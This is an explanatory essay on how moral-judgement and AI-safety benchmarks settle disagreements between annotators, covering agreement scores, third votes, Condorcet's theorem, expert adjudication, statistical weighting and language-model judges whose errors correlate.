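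A third vote given in isolation leaves A's and B's labels as they were, so the project can still calculate a sound agreement score from those labels if it kept them. Including the result of the vote in the calculation causes problems.

The crudest mistake is to replace each losing label with the winning one before comparing the two files. In the first example, which has 30 conflicts, this raises agreement from 0.70 to 1.00 because it removes every difference.

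A less obvious mistake is to report how often the annotators agreed with the final label. Both A and B match it on the 70 scenarios where they agreed. On each of the 30 conflicts, one of them matches it and the other doesn't, whichever way C votes. Their average agreement with the final label is therefore (70 + 15) / 100 = 0.85. With two possible labels, this average is always:

(1 + raw agreement) / 2

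It contains no information beyond the original raw agreement, but it looks much better. Two people tossing coins would score about 0.75.

Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, but this can also produce a misleading score. A project might enter every vote it has, with three for each conflict and two for every other scenario. If C says "wrong" on half of the 30 conflicts, alpha rises from 0.40 to 0.48, although A and B agree no more than before. C voted only on the conflicts, where any vote had to match A's or B's label, and not on the other 70 scenarios, where C might have disagreed with both. To include C fairly, the project would need C's labels for all 100 scenarios or for a random sample of them.

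### Agreement with an adjudicated label

Researchers often compare a model's labels with the final, adjudicated human labels. This is a reasonable way to test the model, but it doesn't measure how much the annotators agreed with each other, and the two scores can differ widely. In *TenetBench*, the model's AC1 with the adjudicated label was about 0.92 on whether an answer broke the relevant code. On the same question, AC1 between pairs of the three specialists was 0.73, 0.81 and 0.84.

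A model can agree with the final labels more often than specialists agree with each other without judging better than they do. Suppose a correct answer exists, and two annotators each find it 90% of the time but make their mistakes independently. They will match each other on only 82% of scenarios (0.9² + 0.1²), since either person's mistake can cause a mismatch. A model that is also right 90% of the time would match a perfect final label on 90% of scenarios, so it would appear to outperform the annotators despite being equally accurate. Real adjudicated labels aren't perfect, but Anichkov and colleagues expect them to contain less noise than one specialist's ratings, and they treat the lower agreement between specialists as a measure of how hard the task is for people.

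The adjudicated label also depends heavily on the adjudicator. All three specialists gave the same rating on 75% of the 1,860 items, and one adjudicator decided the remaining 465 or so. A model that matches the final label on those items is matching one person's decision, and without a second adjudicator, it is unknown whether someone else would have decided the same way.

Among the 660 answers to legitimate requests, the adjudicated labels contain 90 violations, whereas a majority vote would have produced 125. In at least 35 cases, then, the adjudicator must have overruled a majority that saw a violation. The model found 81 violations, nine fewer than the adjudicated labels. Anichkov and colleagues report that the difference between the model and the adjudicated labels is not statistically significant, but the model would have been 44 violations short of the majority vote.

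The adjudicator may have been right in all 35 cases. A second adjudicator could independently decide a sample of the conflicts, and their agreement with the first would show how reproducible those decisions are.

### Agreeing on the wrong label

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and both misreport an event. Shared mistakes like these count as agreement in the coefficients, and no third annotator would step in because there is no conflict to settle.

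Shared information can have a similar effect. The specialists and the model in *TenetBench* both saw two notes about each request, describing its ethical tension and how it was meant to lead to a violation. When the researchers removed the notes from the model's instructions and reran it on the 1,200 answers to conflicting requests, its AC1 with the human labels fell from 0.915 to 0.872. The model's labels with and without the notes differed on 83 answers. The human label matched the one made with the notes in 60 of these cases and the one made without them in 17.

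The notes may have helped both the specialists and the model notice real violations. They may also have led both to report a violation because the request was designed to produce one. The agreement score would be high in either case, and Anichkov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require labels from specialists who hadn't seen the notes.

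## What a third vote does to the error rate

Agreement scores can't show whether labels are right, but the usual reason for collecting a third vote is that it makes them right more often. The argument has three premises:

- Each scenario has a correct label.
- Each annotator chooses the correct label more often than not.
- Annotators make their mistakes independently, so one person's mistake on a scenario doesn't make another person's more likely.

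A majority of three annotators is wrong less often than one annotator if the scenario has a correct label, each annotator is more likely than not to choose it, and their mistakes are independent. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the general result, now known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the second condition "competence" and the third "independence", and they argue that it is hard to justify both at once. The first condition fails for contested scenarios, so the argument applies only where the project's guidelines settle the answer.

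### The arithmetic

Suppose annotators A, B and C are each right on 80% of scenarios, and there are two possible labels. A and B separately label 1,000 scenarios. C labels only the scenarios on which they disagree, without seeing their labels.

| First two labels | Scenarios | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 256 | 64 |
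| Total | 1,000 | 896 | 104 |

A alone would have made 200 mistakes, so the procedure removes nearly half of them. In general, if each annotator is right with probability *p*, A and B are both right on a share *p*² of scenarios and conflict on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*). C settles a share *p* of those conflicts correctly:

accuracy = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *p* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The last expression is the probability that at least two of three annotators are right, so it is also the accuracy of a project that collects three labels for every scenario. The two procedures even produce the same label for each scenario, because C can't outvote A and B when they agree. This assumes that C judges a scenario the same way whether C sees every scenario or only the conflicts. Calling C only when needed takes 2 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) votes per scenario, or 2,320 in the example instead of 3,000.

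The project loses some information by skipping those 680 votes. C would have disagreed with A and B on 160 of the scenarios where they agreed. In 128 of those cases C would have been mistaken, and in the other 32 C would have been right but outvoted.

On a conflict, A's and B's votes cancel out, so the final label is simply C's. It is right 80% of the time, like any single annotator's label, whereas a label on which A and B agreed is right 94% of the time (640 out of 680). If the project tossed a coin for each conflict instead, it would get 160 of them right and 800 scenarios right overall, exactly as many as A alone. The whole improvement comes from C doing better than the coin:

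gain = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (*p* − ½)

The gain is 0.096 at *p* = 0.8, close to its maximum, because more accurate annotators have fewer conflicts to settle and less accurate ones settle them less well. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, likewise put the maximum gain from this policy at about 0.1, compared with almost 0.2 for a vote among up to seven people. Their paper is mainly about training data, where labelling new examples once can be a better use of money than relabelling old ones, but they consider high accuracy essential for test sets such as benchmarks.

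### Origins in engineering and clinical trials

Computer engineers used the same formula decades before moral benchmarks existed. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, describe a computer with three copies of each part and a circuit that passes on the majority's output, an idea they credit to the mathematician John von Neumann. The system works if at least two copies work, so its reliability is 3*R*² − 2*R*³, where *R* is the reliability of one copy. This is the accuracy formula above, rearranged, and it too assumes independent failures. Designers of a later NASA system saved computing time by starting the third copy only when the first two disagreed.

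Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, combined the NASA rule with Condorcet's theorem to make a "2 + 1" reader scheme for clinical trials. Two doctors separately score a video of a patient's colon for inflammation, and a third scores it only if their scores differ. Gottlieb and Hussain found in tests that pairs of experts gave different scores to about 40% of videos, so they expected to need the third doctor in 30% to 50% of cases.

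When two readers agree, they already form a majority of three, so a third vote could not change the result. Gottlieb and Hussain make this point in response to a possible objection to stopping after two votes, which is that in jury theory two voters do worse than one because they can tie. Their case for the scheme was theoretical, as they had no trial results yet.

### Mistakes that A and B share

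In the example, A and B agree on the wrong label for 40 scenarios. The project never examines these, and a model that answers them correctly loses points. A better tie-breaker doesn't help. If an adjudicator settles conflicts with accuracy *s*, the final accuracy is:

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.95, this gives an accuracy of 0.944, clearly better than the 0.896 from a third annotator. Even an adjudicator who is always right can't raise accuracy above 0.96, because the adjudicator never sees the 40 shared mistakes.

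Asking the adjudicator to reread the agreed scenarios as well would help little here. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time would correct 38 of the 40 mistakes but spoil 32 of the 640 correct labels, a net gain of six labels for 680 extra readings. Leaving agreed labels alone is therefore reasonable if mistakes are independent, but much less so if they aren't.

Regulators of medical tests have faced a related problem. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration called it inadequate to evaluate a new test against an imperfect standard by resolving only the results on which they differ, according to The Gray Sheet's trade-press report *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*. If the new test and the standard make the same mistake, nobody looks at that result again.

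Some clinical trials recheck only one of the two possible labels, which resembles re-examining conflicts but has a different weakness. A doctor at the hospital first decides whether an event, such as a heart attack, has occurred. Only suspected events go to a central assessor, whose decision is final. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, advise against this in most cases. It reduces false alarms, because two people have to make the same mistake to produce one, but one person's mistake is enough to miss an event. They also find the rule contradictory, because the first doctor is trusted to rule an event out but not to confirm one.

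A moral labelling project would follow this rule if B reread only the scenarios that A had marked "wrong". Suppose 500 of the 1,000 scenarios are truly "wrong" and both annotators are again right 80% of the time. By the formulas of Kahan and colleagues, the final labels would include 180 missed "wrong" scenarios and 20 others mislabelled "wrong". These 200 mistakes are as many as A would have made alone, even though the project collected 500 more votes. The dataset would also have only 340 scenarios labelled "wrong".

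Re-examining conflicts treats the two labels equally. B reads all 1,000 scenarios, so a mistake by A in either direction becomes final only if B or C makes it too. This means more work for B. Kahan and colleagues suggest a compromise for trials, in which the first doctor sends on every case except those that definitely aren't events. This works only if the doctor can reliably recognise those non-events.

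### When annotators make the same mistakes

Now suppose A, B and C are still each right 80% of the time, but on half the scenarios all three make the same judgement, right or wrong. On the other half, they make mistakes independently.

| Per 1,000 scenarios | Independent mistakes | Same judgement on half |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between A and B | 320 | 160 |
| Raw agreement | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa, with evenly split labels | 0.36 | 0.68 |
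| Mistakes shared by A and B | 40 | 120 |
| Conflicts settled wrongly | 64 | 32 |
| Final accuracy | 0.896 | 0.848 |

Agreement, as measured by kappa, rises from too low for even tentative conclusions to just high enough for them, by the convention that Artstein and Poesio describe. But accuracy falls, with the number of wrong labels rising from 104 to 152. Adding more votes from similar people can't raise accuracy above 0.90, because 100 labels would still be wrong on the half where everyone judges alike.

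Rereading agreed scenarios is much more useful in this case. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time and doesn't share the annotators' mistakes would correct a net 78 agreed labels instead of six.

Kahan and colleagues make the same point with false alarms in trials. If three assessors each wrongly report an event in 10% of the cases without one, and their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly reports an event in 2.8% of those cases. If the three always make the same judgement, the rate stays at 10%.

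They also simulated trials of 1,000 patients to see how the number of assessors affects power, the chance of detecting a real treatment effect. With perfect assessment, power was 80%. When assessors were wrong 20% of the time, using three instead of one raised power from 40.1% to 55.9% if the correlation between assessors was 0.10, and from 39.6% to 39.7% if it was 0.90.

Published correlations between central assessors of bowel videos range from 0.50 to 0.83, and Kahan and colleagues conclude that using more than three assessors rarely helps much. But these correlations may overstate how many mistakes assessors share, because assessors also agree when they are both right. If scenarios were split evenly between two labels, two annotators who were each right 95% of the time would have a kappa of 0.81 even if their mistakes were independent.

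When two annotators label a scenario separately, neither can copy the other, but the scenario can still mislead them both. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes aren't independent in Condorcet's sense because they all see the same evidence. If an innocent defendant closely resembles the murderer on a security video, most jurors will probably make the same mistake, even without discussing it.

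Annotators are in a similar position, since they all read the same short text. In the nurse scenario, A and B might both miss the words "though he did". They also follow the same guidelines, so an unclear rule can mislead both.

A software engineering experiment tested independence directly. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same missile-warning program without discussing it. In 1984, they ran the 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

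Some of the shared faults came from the same reasoning error. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers. Moral labelling is a very different task, so the tenfold excess doesn't apply to it, but the experiment shows that people can work separately and still make mistakes in the same places.

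**Estimating accuracy from conflicts.** Shared mistakes also make it risky to infer accuracy from the number of conflicts. If mistakes are independent, a conflict rate *c* implies that each annotator has an accuracy of:

*p* = (1 + √(1 − 2*c*)) / 2

In the *Moral Safety in LLMs* dilemmas, pairs of annotators disagreed about the preferable action roughly a third of the time. If all those disagreements were independent mistakes, each annotator would be correct about 79% of the time and a majority vote of three about 88%.

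But in the example where annotators judge alike on half the scenarios, they conflict on 16% of scenarios, so the formula gives an individual accuracy of 91% and a final error rate of about 2%. The true error rate is 15%, and the project would not be able to detect the difference from its own votes.

### When most annotators are wrong

If annotators are wrong more often than right, a third vote makes the labels worse. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) points out that quality then keeps falling as the number of annotators grows.

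| Accuracy of one annotator | Conflicts per 1,000 | Accuracy after a third vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 480 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 480 | 0.648 |
| 0.7 | 420 | 0.784 |
| 0.8 | 320 | 0.896 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.972 |

The conflict rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because annotators with an accuracy of 0.4 disagree exactly as often as annotators with an accuracy of 0.6.

Trained annotators can be good overall and still do worse than chance on one kind of scenario. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that a voter who discovered they were worse than chance could simply reverse every judgement, but that remedy is for people who are wrong in general. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to ignore the law, and a scenario describes a man crossing an empty street against a red light. The correct label is "not wrong", but if 60% of annotators forget the rule and mark it "wrong", a majority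 of three will choose the incorrect label about 65% of the time.

High average accuracy can hide such scenarios. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on 800 ordinary scenarios but only 40% of the time on 200 misleading ones. Their average accuracy is still 80%. A third vote reduces the mistakes on ordinary scenarios from 80 to about 22, but increases those on misleading scenarios from 120 to about 130. The final accuracy is 84.8%, the same as when annotators judged alike on half the scenarios. Misleading scenarios are also overrepresented among the conflicts, so C settles only 70% of the conflicts correctly.

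Condorcet's argument needs competence and independence to hold in the same sense. Here they conflict in the way Dietrich and Spiekermann describe. Across all 1,000 scenarios, the annotators are competent, but their mistakes aren't independent because so many fall on the same 200. Within any single scenario, their mistakes may well be independent, but the annotators aren't competent on the misleading scenarios.

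In this example, a very large panel would be no more accurate than one annotator. It would label nearly all the ordinary scenarios correctly and nearly all the misleading ones incorrectly, for an accuracy of 0.80. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that accuracy keeps improving as groups grow if there are at least as many scenarios where an annotator's accuracy is 0.6 as where it is 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 0.5. Even then, the group's accuracy levels off below 100%.

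Annotators can also differ in accuracy. If three people are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, which is barely better than the best of them. If their accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only 91% of the time, and the project would do better to use the best annotator's labels alone. But identifying the best annotator requires scenarios with trusted answers.

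### Three or more labels

With three possible labels, such as "wrong", "not wrong" and "depends on the circumstances", some conflicts end in a three-way split. Suppose each annotator chooses the correct label 80% of the time and each of the two incorrect labels 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 scenarios, a majority chooses the correct label on 896 and an incorrect one on 56. The other 48 have no majority.

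The number of correct majorities is the same as before, but some of the former mistakes now show up as three-way splits. A and B also agree on a wrong label less often, 20 times instead of 40, because when both are wrong they may now choose different labels. This advantage shrinks if one incorrect label is much more tempting than the other.

The project needs a rule for the splits. They made up 4.5% of items in *AURA-Eval*, close to the 4.8% in this example. Gottlieb and Hussain expected fewer than 5% in their trials and recommended investigating each one, since it might come from a misunderstanding or a clerical error. If a decision was urgent, they would take the middle score. A moral dataset could do the same with an ordered scale from "acceptable" to "very wrong", but there is no middle label when annotators choose which moral value a speaker is invoking.

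Dietrich and Spiekermann report a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin that extends the theorem for very large groups to more than two options. Voters need not be right more than half the time, as long as they choose the correct option more often than any particular incorrect one. With only three votes, the benefit can be small. If annotators choose the correct label 40% of the time and each of two incorrect labels 30% of the time, a majority vote that settles three-way splits at random raises accuracy from 40% to 42.4%.

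## Peers, experts, discussion and language models as ways to settle a conflict

Some projects settle a conflict with a third vote or expert adjudication, while others ask the two annotators to talk until they agree, or let a language model decide. The method affects how accurate the dataset is and whose moral judgement it records.

| Method | What the decider sees | Whose judgement becomes the label | Cost of each conflict | Main way it fails |
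|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind third vote | The scenario and guidelines | One more annotator's | One more label | C makes the same mistake as A or B |
| Expert adjudication | Usually both labels and any comments as well | The expert's | An expert's time | One person's views decide every conflict |
| Discussion | The other annotator's label and reasons | Both annotators', or the more forceful one's | Two people's time | One gives way without being convinced |
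| Language model's vote | Whatever the prompt contains | The model's, as shaped by its developer and the prompt | Very little | The model shares mistakes with the models being tested |

Projects can also use statistics to weight the votes they already have, without asking anyone new.

### How often projects use each method

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. About 200 of these described labelling that might require combining several labels into one. Of those, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had a skilled person, often an expert, choose the final labels. Only 8% mentioned sending ties to extra workers or experts. Another 46% didn't clearly explain how they reached their final labels, so the true shares could be quite different.

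Only three datasets reported weighting annotators statistically, and one of those used the method just to filter out spammers.

The survey covers text datasets in general, from leading language-processing venues, and its list of papers dates from November 2022, before labelling by language models became common. It doesn't give a separate figure for discussion. Klie classified all the papers alone, rechecking them several times, so nobody knows how much a second reader would have agreed.

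### Peers who vote and peers who talk

Discussion works well when one annotator has made a slip. If A missed the words "though he did" in the nurse scenario, B can point them out and settle the conflict. In a blind third vote, C might miss the same words. Even if C sides with B, nobody finds out why A disagreed.

But A may also switch to B's label because B is more senior, more confident or more stubborn. The agreed label is the same in either case, so readers can't tell which happened unless the project records the original labels and the reason for the change.

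*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used discussion to settle disagreements about one judgement and voting for another. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors undermine learning, for example by giving students answers they should work out themselves. Pairs of undergraduates first checked whether each student's question was realistic and scientifically sound. They discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided if they still couldn't agree.

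Later, three crowd workers judged whether each conversation involved the type of risk assigned to it. They could answer "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and the majority answer became the final label. In one example, a student asks the tutor to check some reasoning. The assigned risk was that the tutor might weaken students' ability to monitor their own learning. Two workers thought the conversation didn't fit that risk and one thought it did, so it was labelled "not aligned".

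All three workers gave different answers on 152 of 3,600 instances, or 4.2%, and the senior researcher settled these. In each case one worker answered yes, one no and one "unsure", which amounts to a tie with an abstention. The percentage is uncertain because Hazra and colleagues also write that each of the 24 workers labelled 150 instances. That makes 3,600 labels, enough for three votes on only 1,200 instances. If 1,200 is the right denominator, 12.7% of instances needed the senior researcher.

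Agreement was higher among the undergraduates (a kappa of 0.82) than among the crowd workers (0.69). The two groups had different training and answered different questions, so this doesn't show that discussion works better than voting.

*AURA-Eval* also let its reviewers leave a conflict unsettled. They assigned final labels, which the dataset stores apart from the original votes, but dropped eight of the 251 sampled items. Four had no clear user request in the scenario, and the other four had several defensible labels. A third vote can't identify items like these, because C has to choose a label and the choice looks like an answer.

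### Does an expert see more, or just different cases?

An expert may settle conflicts more accurately than a third annotator, although even a perfect adjudicator can't correct mistakes that A and B share. Experts also cost more. Hazra and colleagues give two inconsistent sets of pay rates, but in both, doctoral students earned at least 50% more than crowd workers.

A recent medical study seems to show a large benefit from expertise. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to health questions and split them into short sections. The first annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, marked whether each section contained a factual error. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections, most of them disputed.

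| Pairs of people who judged the same section | Both found an error | Neither found an error | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotators | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Medical experts | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Fact-checkers | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The three rows describe different sections, so selection explains much of the contrast between them. The first annotators saw everything the chatbots had written, whereas the adjudicators saw sections that a person or a language model had already flagged as suspect.

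Comparing judgements of the same 834 sections removes part of this problem. On average, a medical expert found an error that a first annotator had not in 70.3% of cases, and the reverse happened in 2.6%. But these figures also depend on how the sections were selected. The pool included 389 sections because only the language model GPT-5 had flagged them, and another 35 because GPT-5 and every annotator had missed an error that the researchers expected to find. The selection therefore ensured that the first annotators had marked about half the pool "no error".

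The adjudicators also had more help than the first annotators. A first annotator had to notice errors unprompted in a whole answer, which averaged eight sections, while an adjudicator looked at one section and then read comments describing the suspected error. Some medical experts who initially saw no error changed their minds after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could have the same effect. However, the comments can't account for all the major errors the experts reported, because the experts reported one in 35% of their judgements before seeing any comments.

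The two groups also applied slightly different standards. Under the guidelines, checking references wasn't part of the first annotators' task, but the medical experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy.

The adjudicators' advantage probably came largely from looking closely at a suspicious passage, rather than from expertise alone. The best evidence for this is that medical professionals were among the first annotators and also missed most of the errors. Across all backgrounds, a first annotator caught only about 21% of the errors in the set of labels that included the experts' decisions.

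A project could measure expertise separately by giving both groups the same mixture of disputed and undisputed items and showing the comments to half of each group. This would be easy to do with moral datasets. An adjudicator who sees only conflicts, each with a "wrong" label attached, may begin to expect wrongdoing. The project could check for this by adding scenarios on which A and B agreed.

The adjudicators also disagreed with one another. Pairs of medical experts gave the same judgement on 81% of sections, but because they nearly always said "error", their alpha was only 0.05. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as another perspective on the data instead of a final source of truth.

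### Who would be an expert on a moral question?

We can learn over time which doctors to trust about safe doses by seeing whose judgements turn out to be wrong, but no later result would show that an adjudicator was wrong about the nurse. Expertise is easier to define when the task is to apply a written standard, such as the professional codes in *TenetBench*, because someone who knows the code well can make fewer mistakes in applying it. If the task is only to judge whether an action is wrong, there are at least three plausible candidates for the role of expert.

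**Philosophers** have practice in drawing distinctions that other annotators may miss. A moral philosopher would probably notice if A had judged the nurse's character and B the lie, and could check whether the project's answer about this lie fits its answers about others. This makes philosophers useful for finding inconsistent labels and unclear questions, but it is less obvious that they should decide the answer. One philosopher may think lying is wrong even when it comforts someone, while another looks mainly at the consequences. Both can reason without error and reach opposite labels, so the project's choice of philosopher may determine the label.

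**Affected people** know things that a short scenario leaves out. Bereaved relatives may know whether a comforting lie still comforts them a year later, and nurses know what families ask and what happens when they discover the truth. Consulting them is also arguably fairer, since they live with the consequences if an AI system learns the wrong lesson. But nurses and relatives may have opposing interests, relatives will differ among themselves, and a person's own experience may be unlike the case described. Their knowledge helps most when the conflict is about how an action affects people, but it can't by itself settle how to weigh honesty against comfort.

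Ordinary peers are the best people to settle a conflict if the benchmark is meant to measure agreement with common moral opinion. Their votes are direct evidence of that opinion, and an expert who overrules them applies a different standard. But one peer is a very small sample of the public, and a group recruited in one place may not represent the public either.

A project has to decide what its labels mean before it can decide who is qualified to settle a conflict. If a label means "most adults in this country would call this wrong", the project needs peers from across the country. If it means "this breaks the project's rule on deception", the project needs someone who knows the rule. If it means that the action simply is wrong, there is no uncontroversial expert, and the project should at least state what kind of person decided.

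### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is careful and another clicks at random. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. For moral labels, it would work as follows:

1. Give each scenario a provisional label, usually the majority's choice.
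2. For each annotator, calculate how often they chose each label when the provisional label was "wrong" and when it was "not wrong". These separate rates distinguish an unusually strict annotator from a careless one.
3. Use the rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every scenario, so that more reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

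Suppose the method estimates that A is right 95% of the time and B and C only 65%. A labels a scenario "wrong", and B and C label it "not wrong". If both labels are equally common and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of "wrong" are:

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.35 / 0.65)² ≈ 5.5

This corresponds to a probability of about 85%, so A outweighs the other two.

MACE, a similar method from 2013, assumes that an annotator labels each item either correctly or according to a personal habit. It estimates how often each annotator follows habit, and would give very little weight to the labels of someone who clicks "not wrong" for every scenario.

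These methods need more overlap between annotators than tie-breaking provides. With two labels and three annotators, the Dawid-Skene model has seven unknowns, namely the true share of "wrong" scenarios and two error rates for each person. If all three people label everything, the frequencies of the eight possible vote patterns give seven independent numbers, which is just enough. If the third person votes only when the first two disagree, there are six patterns and five independent numbers, too few to determine all the error rates. A project could address this by rotating a larger group of annotators through the three roles or by making simplifying assumptions.

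A more serious problem is that the model cannot distinguish moral disagreement from error. If one annotator sincerely thinks that comforting lies are wrong and labels every such scenario accordingly, while the others disagree, the model estimates a high error rate for that annotator and gives their labels less weight on later scenarios too. Klie and colleagues repeat a warning that majority voting can override valid minority views. Statistical weighting can make this worse, because holding a minority view on one topic can reduce an annotator's influence on others.

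Klie and colleagues cite studies in which such models produced better labels than a majority vote, but they also call the majority vote a strong baseline. One paper in their survey got better results from simple voting than from statistical weighting. The extra complexity is most likely to be worthwhile when a project has many crowdworkers of very uneven quality and a task with right answers.

### A language model's vote

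A language model can supply another vote at little cost, and a project can keep that vote blind by leaving A's and B's labels out of the prompt. A model may also flag problems that people miss. In the medical study, the experts confirmed about 90% of the errors that GPT-5 had flagged in the disputed sections, although its comments may have influenced them. They also found errors in 173 sections that GPT-5 had passed.

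A model that settles conflicts over moral questions may favour the same values every time. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families to choose between actions that represented six moral values. When all six were available, the models most often chose care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. If two labellers disagreed because one put loyalty first and the other put care first, such a model would probably side with care each time. A group of human tie-breakers would be more likely to vary in their choices.

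How the question was asked also affected the answers. GPT-4o rarely chose the action representing sanctity from a list, but it endorsed the same kind of action fairly often when asked about it alone. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A project can test its own model by rewording a sample of conflicts and counting how many votes change.

Using several models helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about two effective votes. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

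Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they all make the same errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

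The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem. The average correlation was still 0.389 between models from different families, compared with about 0.44 within a family. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the overall correlation to 0.456. The Dawid-Skene method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on this task and raised it by at most 0.8 points on three others. The method can't detect a mistake that most of the panel makes.

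Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have been worth four to six independent votes on the same kinds of task, so people share mistakes too, but less often. None of the tasks involved moral judgement, and some shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings, because the correct answer was whatever most people chose. Still, Jotautaitė and colleagues found similar moral preferences, which is a reason to expect correlated votes on moral scenarios.

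For a project with two human annotators, the more important number is how often the model makes the same mistakes as they do. Kohli didn't test mixed panels and leaves open whether they would be more independent.

### When models help to set the answers

Jotautaitė and colleagues used GPT-4o at almost every stage of building their dataset. The model wrote more than 2,500 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, and scored them on 20 questions about quality, such as whether the actions were equally compelling. The team kept 1,079 of the highest-scoring and most balanced dilemmas. One author also graded 10% by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92% of cases.

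GPT-4o was then one of the models tested, and its preferences were the most consistent. It may have been a more consistent model, or dilemmas in its own style may have been easier for it to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that using one model to write and check the dataset may have introduced biases specific to that model. The circularity is limited because GPT-4o scored the quality of the dilemmas, and the study didn't mark any moral choice as correct.

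The problem becomes more serious when a model's vote decides the correct answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios, A and B are each right 80% of the time and disagree on 320. Model M, which is also right 80% of the time, settles the conflicts. The project later uses the finished benchmark to test M and another model, N, which is equally accurate but makes different mistakes.

| | Matches on 680 agreed scenarios | Matches on 320 conflicts | Score |
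|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 520 | 320 | 84.0% |
| Model N | 520 | about 218 | 73.8% |

If M gives the same answers again, it matches the label in every conflict, because it chose those labels. It therefore scores ten points higher than N despite being no more accurate. A newer version of M would probably have part of this advantage, as would any other model that tends to make M's mistakes.

Something similar happened in the medical study, where GPT-5's flags partly determined which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 or used a Gemini model instead, the results matched the adjudicated labels less well than the original run had. The new runs could flag errors that no adjudicator had reviewed, and those flags counted against them.

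Having people check a sample of the labels can put a limit on how much wrong labels affect the results. If a share *e* of the final labels is wrong, correcting them would change any model's score by at most *e*, and the gap between two models by at most 2*e*. In the example, 10.4% of the labels are wrong, so the true gap could be up to 20.8 points smaller or larger than the one observed. That range is too wide to show that M is better. If a check found that only 1% of the labels were wrong, a model with a ten-point lead would still be ahead after correction.

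A small sample leaves *e* uncertain. If the author in the GPT-4o study checked about 108 dilemmas and agreed on 92%, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it has fewer.

A larger sample doesn't help if the checkers are too lenient. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset whose creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later went through the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance alone could hardly produce such a gap with 300 items, so the two groups must have judged errors or chosen items differently.

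In one of two checks on its model judges, *AURA-Eval* compared a panel of five models with human labels on whether an AI agent's action was safe. The panel matched the human label on 78.6% of 84 items. It matched on 37 of the 38 items where the models were unanimous, but on only 29 of the 46 where they were split and a decision was most needed.

The team also tested whether judges favoured models from their own developer. For each tested model that shared a developer with a judge, they replaced that judge with a DeepSeek model and compared the results. The share of actions rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, while the closest frontier and open-weight groups differed by 12.9 points. This is good evidence against favouritism large enough to explain the gap. It doesn't rule out mistakes that the DeepSeek model shares with the other judges, and Kohli's results suggest such mistakes are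 common across developers.

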